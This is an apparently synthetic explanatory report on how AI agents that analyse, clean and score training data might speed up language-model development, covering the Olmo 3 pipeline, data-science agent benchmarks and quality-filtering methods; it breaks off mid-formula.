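# AI automation of data work and its effect on the speed of AI model development

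## Data work in model development and the case for a speed-up

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from examples. Training adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts those examples well. What the model can do after training depends heavily on the examples used. Data work includes finding examples, looking through them, discarding most of them, deciding how much of each kind to keep, and writing the kinds that are missing from the web. It also includes studying test results to decide which data to change next.

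People used to do most data work with ordinary software and a lot of reading. Language models now do a growing share of it, including scoring documents, writing practice problems and running the code that cleans a dataset. If they do it well, the next models might arrive sooner. This is harder to establish than it looks because it depends on several smaller claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

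Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous amount of general text, split into tokens (short words or parts of words), and it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Post-training then teaches specific skills and behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples of what its developers want. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the kinds that earn a reward more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as running a program against test cases. Training compute is the amount of calculation all this takes. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions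 or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, to check whether a change has helped.

### From raw web text to a released model

As Bengio and colleagues point out, outsiders know little about how the most advanced models are developed, so a fully open model gives a better view. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the models, and they released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading commercial models, and a larger laboratory may well divide its effort differently.

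The main source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software extracted the text from the page code. Simple rules then discarded obviously low-quality text, and deduplication removed the copies that accumulate when a crawler revisits the same sites.

| Step | What it removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Page code | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, repetitive text, languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
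| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Fuzzy deduplication | Near-identical copies | 9.8 billion |
| Substring deduplication | Repeated passages of 500 bytes or more | 9.7 billion |

About one document in 26 remained. Classifiers, small models that sort text, then assigned each remaining document to one of 24 topics and, within that topic, to one of 20 quality tiers.

The team also collected 238 million PDFs, mostly from academic sites, and needed people to decide first how to keep private information out of the training set. A conference paper and a bank statement can contain the same name and employer, but only the paper belongs in it. Human annotators went through types of document and considered whether each was meant for the public, and language models then applied the resulting rules across the collection. The annotators were doing exploratory data analysis, which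 means looking through a dataset to learn what it contains before testing any specific claim about it.

Nobody can tell how much of each topic to include just by reading the texts. Training the full model on every candidate mixture would take far too much compute, so the team trained proxy models, which are small models whose results predict how a larger one would perform on the same data. Each had 30 million parameters, about a thousandth of the largest Olmo 3, and was trained on 3 billion tokens from its own mixture of sources. The rule of thumb was five proxies per category of data, so 24 topics require about 120 training runs. The team then used the scores to fit a formula for each benchmark task that predicts performance from the mixture's proportions, and solved for the mixture with the best predicted average, under a limit on how often any text could repeat. The sources kept changing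 during this work, and the PDFs were ready much later than the rest, so the team devised a way to add a late source to a settled mixture without starting over.

After about 5.9 trillion tokens of this data, the team began a stage that Ettinger and colleagues call midtraining, which used 100 billion tokens of denser material aimed at mathematics, code, question answering and reasoning. By the team's own labels, about 57 billion of those tokens are synthetic data, meaning examples written by a model. For one mathematics set, the team took 7,500 problems from the training portion of a benchmark, generated 100 similar problems from each, and added solutions in code and discussions of those solutions. To test a candidate source, they continued training briefly on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and typically compared the result with the same run on web text alone.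 For mathematics, they did 80 of these short runs on 25 sources and used five of the sources in the final mixture. When sources were combined, mixtures heavy in mathematics and code did better on those subjects but worse on general questions. Filtering can't remove this trade-off, so someone had to decide which uses of the model mattered most.

Post-training required other kinds of data. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step before answering, the team used about 2.25 million worked examples for supervised fine-tuning, many with reasoning written by other developers' models. They also used 200,000 pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer the better answer in each pair, and about 105,000 problems for reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team dropped every problem that the model solved in more than five of eight attempts, because training on easy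 problems wastes compute.

Interpreting the test results is also data work, and it is less routine than it sounds. Small models perform no better than chance on many hard benchmarks, so the team looked for measures that are informative at small scale, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer. It removed some benchmarks that were too noisy to guide a decision and kept four others out of development. Scores on those four are held-out scores, because nobody used them to choose the data. The team also searched for contamination, which is test material in the training data that can inflate scores. It found entire test sets in datasets published by other groups. The first version of the search tool failed on one reading-comprehension benchmark because of a text-processing fault.

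About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pretraining, including midtraining, took roughly 47 of those days. The 56 days leave out much of the data work, because it goes into developing the recipe, which is largely ready when training starts.

### Analysing, preparing and creating data

Most of the automation in Olmo 3's pipeline was simple. A quality classifier only scored each document, while people chose the classifier, the cut-off and the next experiment. The newer proposal is to hand those choices to agents. An agent is a language model that runs code and other tools over many steps towards a goal. It works inside a scaffold, which is the set of instructions, tools and rules that developers place around it.

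*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy risks, defines a data agent as an agent whose task is to query, retrieve, transform, join, summarise and act on data. This broad definition covers activities whose success has to be judged in very different ways.

Analysing data means using it to answer a question, such as why sales fell in March or which sources overlap with a model's tests. Someone can often check the answer directly. Preparing data means turning raw material into a training set. Developers can find gross faults by reading the set, but they can only tell whether it is good by training a model on it. Creating data means writing new examples. These also have to be tested by training, and there is the added danger that they are wrong or all alike.

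Much of the research on data agents concerns analysis, or preparation for analysis. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) defines data science as handling and analysing data to extract insights that support decisions. Of the sixteen activities it lists, only data acquisition and data simulation involve generating data. *Data Agents* (2026) divides the field into management, preparation and analysis, with no separate phase for writing training examples. Good performance on company spreadsheets is therefore only limited evidence that an agent can build a training set. It is some evidence because curators spend part of their time on analysis, such as the search for contamination during data preparation for Olmo 3.

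Agents also differ in how much they leave to people. *Data Agents* borrows a scale from driving automation, running from level 0, where humans do everything, to level 5, where the agent works without humans and invents new methods. At level 2, as *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) describes it, an agent uses tools, memory and feedback from its environment to carry out a particular procedure. At level 3, it assembles whole pipelines under human supervision. This difference matters for the speed of development because a level 2 agent saves the time spent carrying out a plan, but a person still has to make the plan and check the results.

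### The labour route and the quality route

Automated data work could speed up model development in two ways. It could save labour, so that the same work takes fewer human hours, even if the resulting dataset is no better. It could also improve the quality of the dataset, so that a model trained on it performs better for the same compute, or equally well for less. For example, an agent would save labour by running those 80 mathematics trials overnight unsupervised, and would raise quality if it found a source that the team had overlooked, even if its search took longer than the human one.

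Saving labour and saving compute affect the release date differently. A dataset that let Olmo 3 match its scores on half the pretraining tokens would have cut about three weeks from the schedule on the same chips. Saving three weeks of curators' time would have brought the release forward only if training had been waiting for the curators, and often it was not, since the team developed its midtraining data while pretraining was under way. Saved labour can lead to saved compute when researchers use the extra hours to try more candidate datasets. But if saving labour makes the data slightly worse, the model needs more compute to reach the same scores.

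Teams also reuse datasets in later models, which adds to the value of improving a dataset relative to the time an agent can save. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a later model from the same project that has a different architecture but reuses part of Olmo 3's post-training recipe. The only change to the data was a minor one, the addition of examples that teach the model to call outside tools. A better dataset can improve several models, but an agent saves no time on work that a team doesn't need to repeat.

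### Four premises

Laid out in full, the case for a speed-up rests on four premises:

1. Agents can do the data work.
2. The data they produce trains better models.
3. Better data makes up a large part of algorithmic progress.
4. Saved labour shortens development.

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less training compute. The argument requires a broad use of the term that includes better data, because narrower uses exclude it and would make the third premise false by definition. The two routes to a speed-up depend on different premises. The labour route requires agents that can do the data work, a development schedule that shortens when they do it, and data that is no worse than before. The quality route could succeed even if people worked as many hours as before, but it requires better data, and the size of the speed-up depends on how much data improvements can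 contribute.

It is easy to design a poor test of whether agents can do data work. Good evidence that they can would show them turning unfamiliar raw material into a finished dataset as well as skilled people do, with few corrections. Evidence against it would show that they succeed only when someone has spelled out the steps, or that finding their errors takes as long as doing the work. Testini and colleagues found that existing evaluations concentrate on tasks with a fixed goal, such as building a predictor for a given target, and largely neglect exploration and data management. Few examine an agent and a person working together. The same survey found that some tests could understate agents' ability because they mark an agent against the steps a human would take. A language model may be able to read a large table directly, without the chart a human analyst would draw.

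The right way to test whether agent-made data trains better models is to train two identical models with equal compute, one on the agent's dataset and the other on the best human-made dataset, and compare their held-out scores, though this is expensive. An in-loop score, which the agent saw and used during its search, is not sufficient evidence because the agent may have tuned the data to the test. Neither is a win over a weak baseline, or a win at proxy scale that disappears in a larger model. The source of the improvement also matters. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation, training a student model on a stronger model's outputs, needs an existing teacher and so cannot directly advance the most capable models. Synthetic data that only passes on a stronger model's skill helps weaker models catch up, but a speed-up at the frontier requires data that improves a model at least as strong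 as the one that generated it.

Researchers could estimate data's share of algorithmic progress by training models with each combination of old and new datasets and old and new training methods, holding compute fixed. If most of the gain came from the methods, even excellent automated curation would add little. A large share from data would support the case that automation could speed up progress by improving data quality. However, the result would only show what data has contributed so far, and the easy improvements may already have been made.

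The step most often taken for granted in the case for a speed-up is that saving labour shortens development. Direct evidence would compare how long similar projects took, with and without agents, from the decision to build a model to its release. Laboratories' figures for their own staff's productivity do not measure development time, and staff can spend fewer hours on a project without finishing it sooner if experiments, chips or evaluations set the pace. In a small example from Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues could not test the full range of datasets for reinforcement learning because each experiment took too much time and computing, and they reused the mixture from the 7-billion-parameter model for the larger one. An agent that proposed mixtures more quickly would still have had to wait for chips to test them.

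## Exploring and cleaning data with AI agents

Whether AI agents can do data work is easiest to test on exploration and cleaning, because researchers can often work out the right answer beforehand. Data cleaning means finding and repairing duplicates, missing values, wrong formats and wrong labels. It depends on exploration because faults have to be noticed before they can be repaired.

### How an agent works through a dataset

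An agent asked a question about a data file usually starts by reading the schema, which lists the columns and the type of value in each. It then prints a few rows, because a column called "score" might hold a percentage, a letter grade or a count of points. Next it writes a short piece of code, runs it, and uses the output to choose what to run next. If the code fails, the agent reads the error message and revises the code. When it has an answer, it writes a report.

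*DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of data-science agents, expresses the loop in two lines:

- (c_t, thought_t) ← A(q, H_t, o_{t−1})
- o_t = E(c_t)

At each step, the agent takes the question, the session history and the last observation, and produces reasoning and code. The environment runs the code and returns a new observation, which may contain text, tables and pictures of plots. Variables stay in memory between steps, as they do in a notebook. Letting three models see their plots instead of only the printed output raised their average scores on all four kinds of task examined, by 2% to 11%, though some of these gains could be due to chance.

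The loop is good at correcting mistakes that produce an error message, but if the code runs and gives a wrong answer, nothing prompts the agent to recheck its work.

### A log with duplicate rows

Suppose a team tests a model and logs each answer in a row with the question's ID, the answer, whether it was correct, and the time. The log has 10,000 rows, 6,200 of them marked correct, which gives an accuracy of 62%. But the test job stopped partway through and, when it restarted, saved 600 of the correct answers a second time. Without the duplicates, there are 9,400 answers, 5,600 of them correct, so the true accuracy is 59.6%.

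The schema contains the first clue, because a column of question IDs suggests that each ID should appear once. Sampling rows is almost no help, since a random sample of 20 has only about a 1 in 440 chance of including both copies of any answer. An agent can find the fault by running code to count the distinct IDs, which returns 9,400 instead of 10,000. Another line of code shows that all the extra rows are correct answers. An agent that averages the "correct" column without these checks gets 62%, and has no reason to revise it because the number is believable.

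An agent can also look for duplicates and miss them. The usual command for removing duplicate rows compares entire rows, and the restarted job gave its copies new timestamps, so the command finds no exact matches, removes nothing and gives no warning. Deleting rows with repeated IDs can also be a mistake, because it would throw away real data if the team had deliberately asked each question several times. The agent has to know what one row represents, and the file may not contain that information.

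If the previous version of the model scored 61%, the 2.4-percentage-point error caused by the duplicates makes a decline look like an improvement.

### Analysis inside another task

When someone asks an agent to work out a model's accuracy from a log, a person will read the result. Agents also analyse data as a step in other tasks. An agent that has to start a training run might open the same log, run two commands to see where the current model is weak, and add more mathematics examples because of what it finds. Nobody asked for this analysis or receives a report on it, so if the agent gets a figure wrong, the only trace of the error is a setting in the training run. Agents that choose training data may do many small analyses like this, one after each experiment.

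Benchmarks mostly measure analysis that someone requested. In *DSAEval*, the agent submits a written report and a notebook with all the code it ran, so a reviewer can retrace the work. If an agent analyzes data on the fly during another task, the reviewer would first have to discover that it had done so. Agents probably check data less carefully when the check isn't the task, but the benchmarks described below do not measure the difference.

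### Scores on four benchmarks

*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a desktop computer, where they see screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard to work in a code editor, a browser and a terminal. Its tasks range from fetching data to training models and drawing charts, and 43% are exploratory analysis. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates data engineering, which turns raw business records into tables ready for analysis, from open-ended analysis of such tables. The 641 questions in *DSAEval* draw on 285 datasets and include work with text and images. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has 102 tasks from the business of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and 242 built on public data. Its average task involves six files and nearly 500 megabytes.

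| Benchmark | Tasks | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAgentBench (Rahman and colleagues) | 275 | Mostly programs that check the finished output | Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 56.7%; people solved 85.1% |
| DAComp (Lei and colleagues) | 210 | Programs for engineering, a language model as judge for analysis | Under 20% success in engineering; average below 40% in analysis |
| *DSAEval* | 641 | Two language models judge reasoning, code and results | Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first of 13 models with 8.16; the lowest scored 5.18 |
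| AgenticDataBench (Sun and colleagues) | 344 | Programs compare the output with a reference answer and give partial credit | Kimi-K2.5 in the Codex scaffold scored 48.8% |

These figures are on different scales. A score of 48.8% with partial credit does not mean that the agent solved 48.8% of the tasks, and a judge's mark differs from both a partial-credit score and the share of tasks solved.

DSAgentBench also measures how well a model can operate a computer screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led *DSAEval*, where agents send code straight to the environment, but solved only 9.2% of DSAgentBench's desktop tasks. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, solved 56.7%. GPT-5 came second with 29.8%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved between 20% and 25%. The open models, which had 2 billion to 72 billion parameters and were trained to operate graphical interfaces, all scored under 1%. Rahman and colleagues inspected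 a sample of these models' runs and attributed 97% to 98% of the failures to misreading or mishandling the screen. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether open models can analyse data. On AgenticDataBench, where agents work through code and commands, the open model Kimi-K2.5 ranked first, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Even the best desktop agent scored well below people on exploratory analysis, at 64.9% against 90.8%, though the human figures come from only three participants, two applied scientists and a master's graduate. Agents had at most 15 actions per task. In a test by Rahman and colleagues, raising the limit to 50 increased the success rate only from 24.5% to 25.8%, but a stronger model might have made more use of the extra actions.

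Performance also depends on the scaffold. Sun and colleagues paired three models with four scaffolds, and no model scored highest in all four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46.7% in one scaffold and 31.6% in Codex, where it often stopped before producing a solution. A laboratory that builds a scaffold around its own model could therefore get better results than a benchmark reports for that model.

For preparing training data, agents' weak areas matter more than their average scores. On *DSAEval*, agents did well at loading and preparing tables and worst at forecasting and training models. They averaged 6.25 on language problems and 6.31 on image problems, while the best models scored close to 8.3 on ordinary data analysis. Sun and colleagues found that merging data from different sources and cleaning text were among the skills on which agents scored lowest, and pretraining sets are mostly text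 from many sources. The benchmarks contain mostly tables, which make up 95% of the data in DSAgentBench and 79% in *DSAEval*. The low engineering scores on DAComp may better indicate how well agents would curate training data, because those tasks require several stages of processing to work together, although they involve company databases.

All of these scores are somewhat old. DSAgentBench appeared in August 2026, but the newest Claude model it includes is Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. The Terminal-Bench project, which maintains tests for agents, says scientific benchmarks are often "released once and then abandoned as models advance". The jump from 9.2% to 56.7% between two successive versions of Claude Sonnet shows how far a published score can lag behind newer models. The scores are better evidence of where agents struggle than of how much the latest models still struggle.

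### Finding patterns planted in a table

A test on newer models gives more favourable results for data cleaning. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) took public tables of 1,000 rows and planted one pattern in each. A separate program checked that the pattern was detectable and had no competing pattern, and another computed the correct answer. Memorising the original table is not enough to answer the question, which matters because language models are trained on many public datasets.

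The six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could run Python on the table. They correctly answered 83.8% of the questions about data quality, such as which label in a column stands for missing values. They correctly answered 41.9% of the questions about how the columns affect an outcome, such as which column's effect peaks at a middle value or which two columns matter only in combination. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86.8% on data quality and 71.9% on effects, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 77.6% and 18.8%.

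In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna had to find the two columns that together had the strongest effect on road traffic. It compared several measures and chose weather description and month, but the pair planted in the data was month and temperature. Weather description and month allow 336 combinations, so 1,000 rows leave about three for each, and with so few rows, chance differences can look like a strong pattern. The wrong answer still looked plausible because the code had worked and people would expect weather to affect traffic.

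Jia and colleagues then gave the agents ready-made summaries of each table, including distributions, correlations, missing values and the fitted effect of each column. Accuracy on effects rose to 68.0%, because the agents no longer had to choose every analysis, but accuracy on data quality barely changed.

The high score on data quality needs a large qualification because most of the questions reveal that something is wrong and roughly what it is. In one, the agent learns that a yes-or-no column marks records for review and has to name the column. In another, it learns how many rows are unusual and has to identify them. None of the tables contains planted duplicate rows. An agent could answer all these questions well and still report 62% for the log of test answers. A scaffold could reduce that risk by counting rows, distinct IDs and missing values in every file before the agent begins. To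 measure how much this would help, researchers would have to plant faults without telling the agent about them.

### Whether repeated runs agree

Most benchmarks report an average, which can hide that an agent succeeds on one run and fails on another with the same data. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła et al., 2026), from the AI company deepsense.ai, examines this problem with a simulated supply chain in which goods move from producers through a wholesaler to shops. Some producers deliver bad batches of certain products. The records never label a batch as bad, but customers buy less of the product and shops reorder less. The agent has to infer which combinations of supplier and product are responsible.

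The score is the Jaccard index, which is the number of combinations in both the agent's list and the true list divided by the number in at least one of them. If there are four true combinations and the agent returns three of them plus one wrong one, three combinations are in both lists and five are in at least one, so the score is 0.6.

The study tested 15 configurations, each a model at a particular level of reasoning effort, five times in each of four conditions. The average score over all 300 runs was 0.36. GPT-5.4 at its highest effort averaged 0.87 and was fairly consistent, with a standard deviation within a condition of about 12% of the mean. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 37% of the mean. In ten of the 15 configurations, the standard deviation was at least half the mean. The data were clear enough for some runs to get everything right, but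 most agents found a workable method on some attempts and missed it on others.

More reasoning helped some models a great deal. GPT-5.4 averaged only 0.37 at low effort. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse at high effort than at low. A less ambiguous prompt did not improve the overall average, but weaker traces in the data lowered it from 0.41 to 0.23.

Łabędzki and colleagues combine the two qualities in a measure they call business utility:

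utility = mean score × e^(−2.25 × CV^0.88)

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. A CV of 0.25 cuts the value of an agent's average roughly in half. GPT-5.4 has the highest utility at 0.70, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.35. Discounting inconsistent agents makes sense because someone has to check their work more often, but the size of the discount is fairly arbitrary. Its two constants come from research on how people weigh financial losses, not from data on the hours analysts spend checking. The study also covers only one business problem, and five runs give only a rough estimate of spread. Runs that still produced no output after a retry counted as zero, so some of the variation comes from failures that a user would notice at once.

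Some disagreement between runs has simple causes. *Building Reliable Data Science Agents with DARE-Bench and PRISM-DS*, a post by Snowflake, which sells data software, reports that even strong models often process data in the wrong order or leave out random seeds. A seed is a number that makes a program's random choices the same each time, so without one the same code can give different results. A scaffold can set the seed automatically.

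Agreement between runs is limited evidence that an analysis is correct, because the runs can share a mistake. GPT-5.4 mini at low effort was consistently poor, scoring almost zero in nearly every run. Similarly, five agents that each average the "correct" column in the test log will all report 62%, even if they have all overlooked the same problem in the log. Repeating an analysis exposes mistakes that vary from run to run. Finding a shared mistake requires a different check, such as comparing the number of rows in the log with the number of questions in the test.

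### Open exploration and checkable answers

Critics often object that these benchmarks reward tasks with a single checkable answer, when real exploration often has none. An analyst may find a different but equally sound explanation, or notice that the question was the wrong one. *DSAEval* makes this criticism and lists nine earlier benchmarks, all of which score agents by code tests, exact matches, multiple-choice answers or a performance figure. Another weakness is that agents can answer some benchmark questions from memory or common patterns without opening the data files, as *DSGym*, a testing environment for data-science agents, points out.

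*DSAEval* instead has two language models judge the work and accept any valid method. Three doctoral candidates marked all 641 answers from one agent, and their marks correlated at 0.87 with the average of the two judges' marks. The judges ranked the 13 agents in nearly the same order, but their overall marks on a single task differed by about one point on average. Their marks are therefore good enough for comparing models over hundreds of tasks, but rather poor for deciding whether to trust a particular analysis.

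A task can allow free-form answers without being exploratory. In one accepted question in *DSAEval*, the agent must compare word frequencies in negative and positive reviews of the video game *Animal Crossing*, using specified software and a specified type of graph. The agent can write its report in many ways, but someone else has already decided what is worth examining. Planted patterns and simulations, as in SleuthBench and the supply-chain study, leave the agent freer to choose its method while keeping a known answer. However, the agent gets no credit for discovering a real flaw that nobody planted.

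The objection is therefore right about what the benchmarks leave out, but agents would not necessarily look better on open exploration. They averaged below 40% on DAComp's open-ended business questions, and most configurations were weak or erratic in the supply-chain study, where the agent has to find its own route through the records. In SleuthBench, agents answered 51.0% of the questions about effects correctly when the wording used statistical terms and 32.8% when it described the same problem as a business concern. Current results suggest that agents fall short most when they have to work out the method for themselves.

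### Why a wrong answer costs more than a crash

When an agent's code crashes, the error message often shows where the problem is, so the agent can fix it and try again. Kimi-K2.5 running in Codex scored highest on AgenticDataBench, but about 40% of its steps failed, compared with 3% to 12% for the other combinations of model and agent framework. Its failure rate was high because it tried many approaches quickly and used the errors to correct itself.

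Wrong answers that look normal are a bigger problem than runs that fail to finish. Each combination tested on AgenticDataBench finished between 88% and 100% of its runs, yet none scored above 48.8%. Most of the lost marks must therefore come from runs that finished with faulty output. Sun and colleagues found that data analysis caused the largest share of failures, often through mistakes in validation, summaries or statistical calculations, and that these mistakes could spread to later stages of a task.

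A made-up example shows how this affects the time saved. Suppose ten analyses take a person two hours each, or 20 hours in total. If an agent does eight correctly and crashes on two, four hours of work remain. If another agent also does eight correctly but gives wrong results for the other two, with no sign of which are wrong, someone has to check all ten. At an hour per check, plus four hours to redo the two wrong analyses, the total is 14 hours. If each check takes as long as the original analysis, the total is 24 hours, four more than without the agent.

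A team that skips the checks and believes the 62% may keep a change to its training data that made the model worse, and then compare later experiments with the wrong figure. It may find the mistake only after using weeks of computing on models that depend on it. People also make mistakes without noticing, and the three participants in DSAgentBench failed 15% of their tasks, so an agent can be worth using without being perfect. But a team usually knows which of its analysts to double-check and on what kind of problem. With most of the configurations in the supply-chain study, a good result on one run did not reliably predict a good result on the next.

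## How models judge the quality of training data

An agent can check a count of duplicate rows, but it can't determine by counting whether a document belongs in a training set. The Olmo 3 team still had 9.7 billion web documents after removing spam and duplicates. Nobody can read that many, so developers use models to score documents and keep those that score well. The scores help only if they correlate with something that improves the finished model, and people define quality differently.

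### Documents, datasets and tasks

Suppose someone explains in a forum post how to stop a certain printer from crashing. The post is full of typos and has no punctuation, but the fix works and appears nowhere else on the web.

Quality could be a property of each individual document. In *What is data quality?*, Xie lists the features people usually mean, such as good grammar, plenty of facts and visible reasoning. The printer post has poor grammar but plenty of facts, although a grader would have to know about printers to recognize them. Xie also points out that scoring documents individually doesn't account for duplicates. If the best document on the web exists in a million copies, picking the million highest-scoring documents gives a dataset of one text repeated a million times.

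A developer could instead treat quality as a property of the whole dataset, and measure it by training a model on the dataset and testing the model. Many copies of one text would then count as a poor dataset, because a model trained on them would do terribly. But this method is expensive, and the developer can't use it to decide whether to keep the printer post, because one document among billions changes the scores by far less than chance does.

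Xie prefers to define quality by how well data suits its use. On this view, data is good if the rules for collecting and filtering it yield models that do well on the tasks people want them for. The post is then valuable for a model that helps people with their printers and almost worthless for one that translates contracts. This is the most defensible definition, but the hard part becomes choosing the tasks. If no test covers the printer, deleting the post won't lower any measured score. Xie admits that choosing data by its effect on a benchmark leaks the test into the training set, and recommends checking held-out scores as well. He also thinks tests can't cover everything a pretrained model might later have to do.

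### Near-copies

Software can remove duplicates without judging which text is good. It usually represents each document as the set of its short, overlapping word sequences and compares two documents by the Jaccard index, the measure of overlap from the supply-chain study. The 12.8 billion documents that reached this step in Olmo 3 would form about 80 billion billion pairs, which is too many to compare.

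A method called MinHash avoids comparing every pair of documents. A hash function turns each word sequence in a document into a number, and the software keeps only the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard index. If the software repeats this with 100 hash functions and two documents match on 90 of the numbers, their index is about 0.9. The software then compares only documents that share a group of matching numbers. It keeps the printer post because no other document resembles it.

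### Resemblance to trusted text

Most quality scores measure how closely a document resembles text that developers already trust. The older way is perplexity, which measures how badly a small language model predicts the document:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave each token based on the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. In the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, Held describes CCNet, a pipeline that trained such a model on Wikipedia and removed web pages whose perplexity under that model was too high. It would probably remove the printer post because of its typos and error codes.

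Classifiers have since become more common. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the procedure. A small model turns each document into a list of numbers, 384 of them in their experiments. A classifier learns to tell a trusted reference set from ordinary web text, then scores the web documents, and the developer keeps the top fraction. An ideal classifier would give document x the score

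s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and on the web. A kind of document three times as common in the reference set scores 0.75. In the filter for GPT-3, as Held points out, the documents worth keeping were the classifier's mistakes, web pages it took for part of the reference set. A perfectly accurate classifier would have kept nothing.

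How well a quality classifier works depends heavily on its reference set. DataComp-LM, a public dataset often called DCLM, used instructions written by models and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. For FineWeb-Edu, a large language model graded a sample of pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to predict the grades. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) compared the two kinds of training data for a classifier. Filtering web text with the classifier trained on the DCLM data led to better models, but the FineWeb-Edu data gave no improvement over unfiltered text. The comparison may understate how well FineWeb-Edu's method works, because its own classifier is much larger than the one tested.

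Distribution matching uses the same two probabilities differently. DSIR (data selection with importance resampling) describes a document by counts of its words and word pairs, and gives it the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_raw(x)

It then draws documents at random, with probability proportional to their weights, so that the sample has roughly the same mix of text as the target. A classifier filter instead keeps every document that scores above its cut-off, whether or not the resulting mix matches the target.

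Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective data. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose, but the models often became worse at predicting the reference set itself. This happened because a document's score rises if it is rare on the web, as well as if it is common in the reference set. Models trained on data chosen with a matching method related to DSIR predicted the reference set better, but they did worse on the science test when the reference was a general set of questions and answers.

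They also tried to find out whether the classifier's score deserves the name quality. If one dataset is really cleaner than another, they argue, training on it should give a better model even when the test consists of the dirtier text:

L(θ_clean, D_dirty) ≤ L(θ_dirty, D_dirty)

L is the prediction error, and θ_clean and θ_dirty are models trained on the two datasets. Datasets with more or fewer scrambled documents mostly followed this pattern, but datasets ranked by the classifier did not. The classifier's score seems to capture something closer to style or subject matter, which happens to suit common benchmarks.

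### Scores taken from training

Influence estimates ask what an example would do to the model. LESS, a method for choosing post-training data, starts from a few examples of the target task and a short trial run. For each candidate it computes the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that the example would make to the model's parameters. It then compares that change with the change each target example would make:

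influence(z, t) = Σ_i η_i · cos(g_i(z), g_i(t))

The sum runs over saved versions of the model, η_i is the size of the training steps at that point, and g_i(z) and g_i(t) are the gradients of the candidate and the target example. The candidate's gradient is adjusted for the training algorithm. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients push the model in the same direction and negative when they conflict. This comes close to Xie's definition, since the score depends on the model and the task. It also takes far more computation than a classifier, because every candidate needs a pass through the model being trained, or one like it.

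EL2N uses the model's error early in training. For an example x with label y, it is the average over several training runs of

‖p(x) − y‖₂

which is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. With two possible labels, a model that gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9 has an error of 0.14, and one that gives it 0.05 has an error of 1.34. Low scores mark examples that the model has already learned and could do without. High scores are ambiguous. The example may be hard and informative, like the printer fix, or somebody may have labelled it wrongly.

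### Asking a language model to grade

A language model can identify the printer post as an answer to a question, which counting word pairs cannot do. But grading billions of documents with a large model is expensive, so FineWeb-Edu used a large model's grades to train a small classifier. The classifier reproduces the large model's judgments, but adds errors of its own. In the bilingual comparison, a classifier predicting whether a page deserved a grade of 3 or more was right 82% of the time.

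Language models cost more to run than simple rules and don't always judge data better. *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (Shrestha, 2026) compared the two on shopping data using F1 scores, which combine how many faults a method finds with how often it is right, and where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.948 at deciding whether two listings described the same product, and a simple rule scored 0.950. The model did better at spotting products listed under the wrong brand, scoring 0.833 against the rule's 0.721, because it could draw on information about which companies make which products. A new prompt that looked better on a small sample lowered the matching score to 0.914 on the full data. Running the model five times and taking a majority vote added only 0.005.

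### What a filter keeps and loses

Take 1,000 documents, 200 of them useful, and a filter that keeps 80% of the useful ones and 10% of the rest.

| | Useful | Useless | Total | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Kept | 160 | 80 | 240 | 67% |
| Removed | 40 | 720 | 760 | 5% |

The filter more than triples the share of useful documents but discards 40 of them. The share after filtering also depends on the share in the starting pool. If only 20 of the 1,000 documents had been useful, the same filter would have kept 16 of them along with 98 useless ones, and just 14% of the documents it kept would have been useful.

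Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much the team can afford to train on. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) proposes a formula for a model's prediction error that includes quality:

L(N, D, Q) = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

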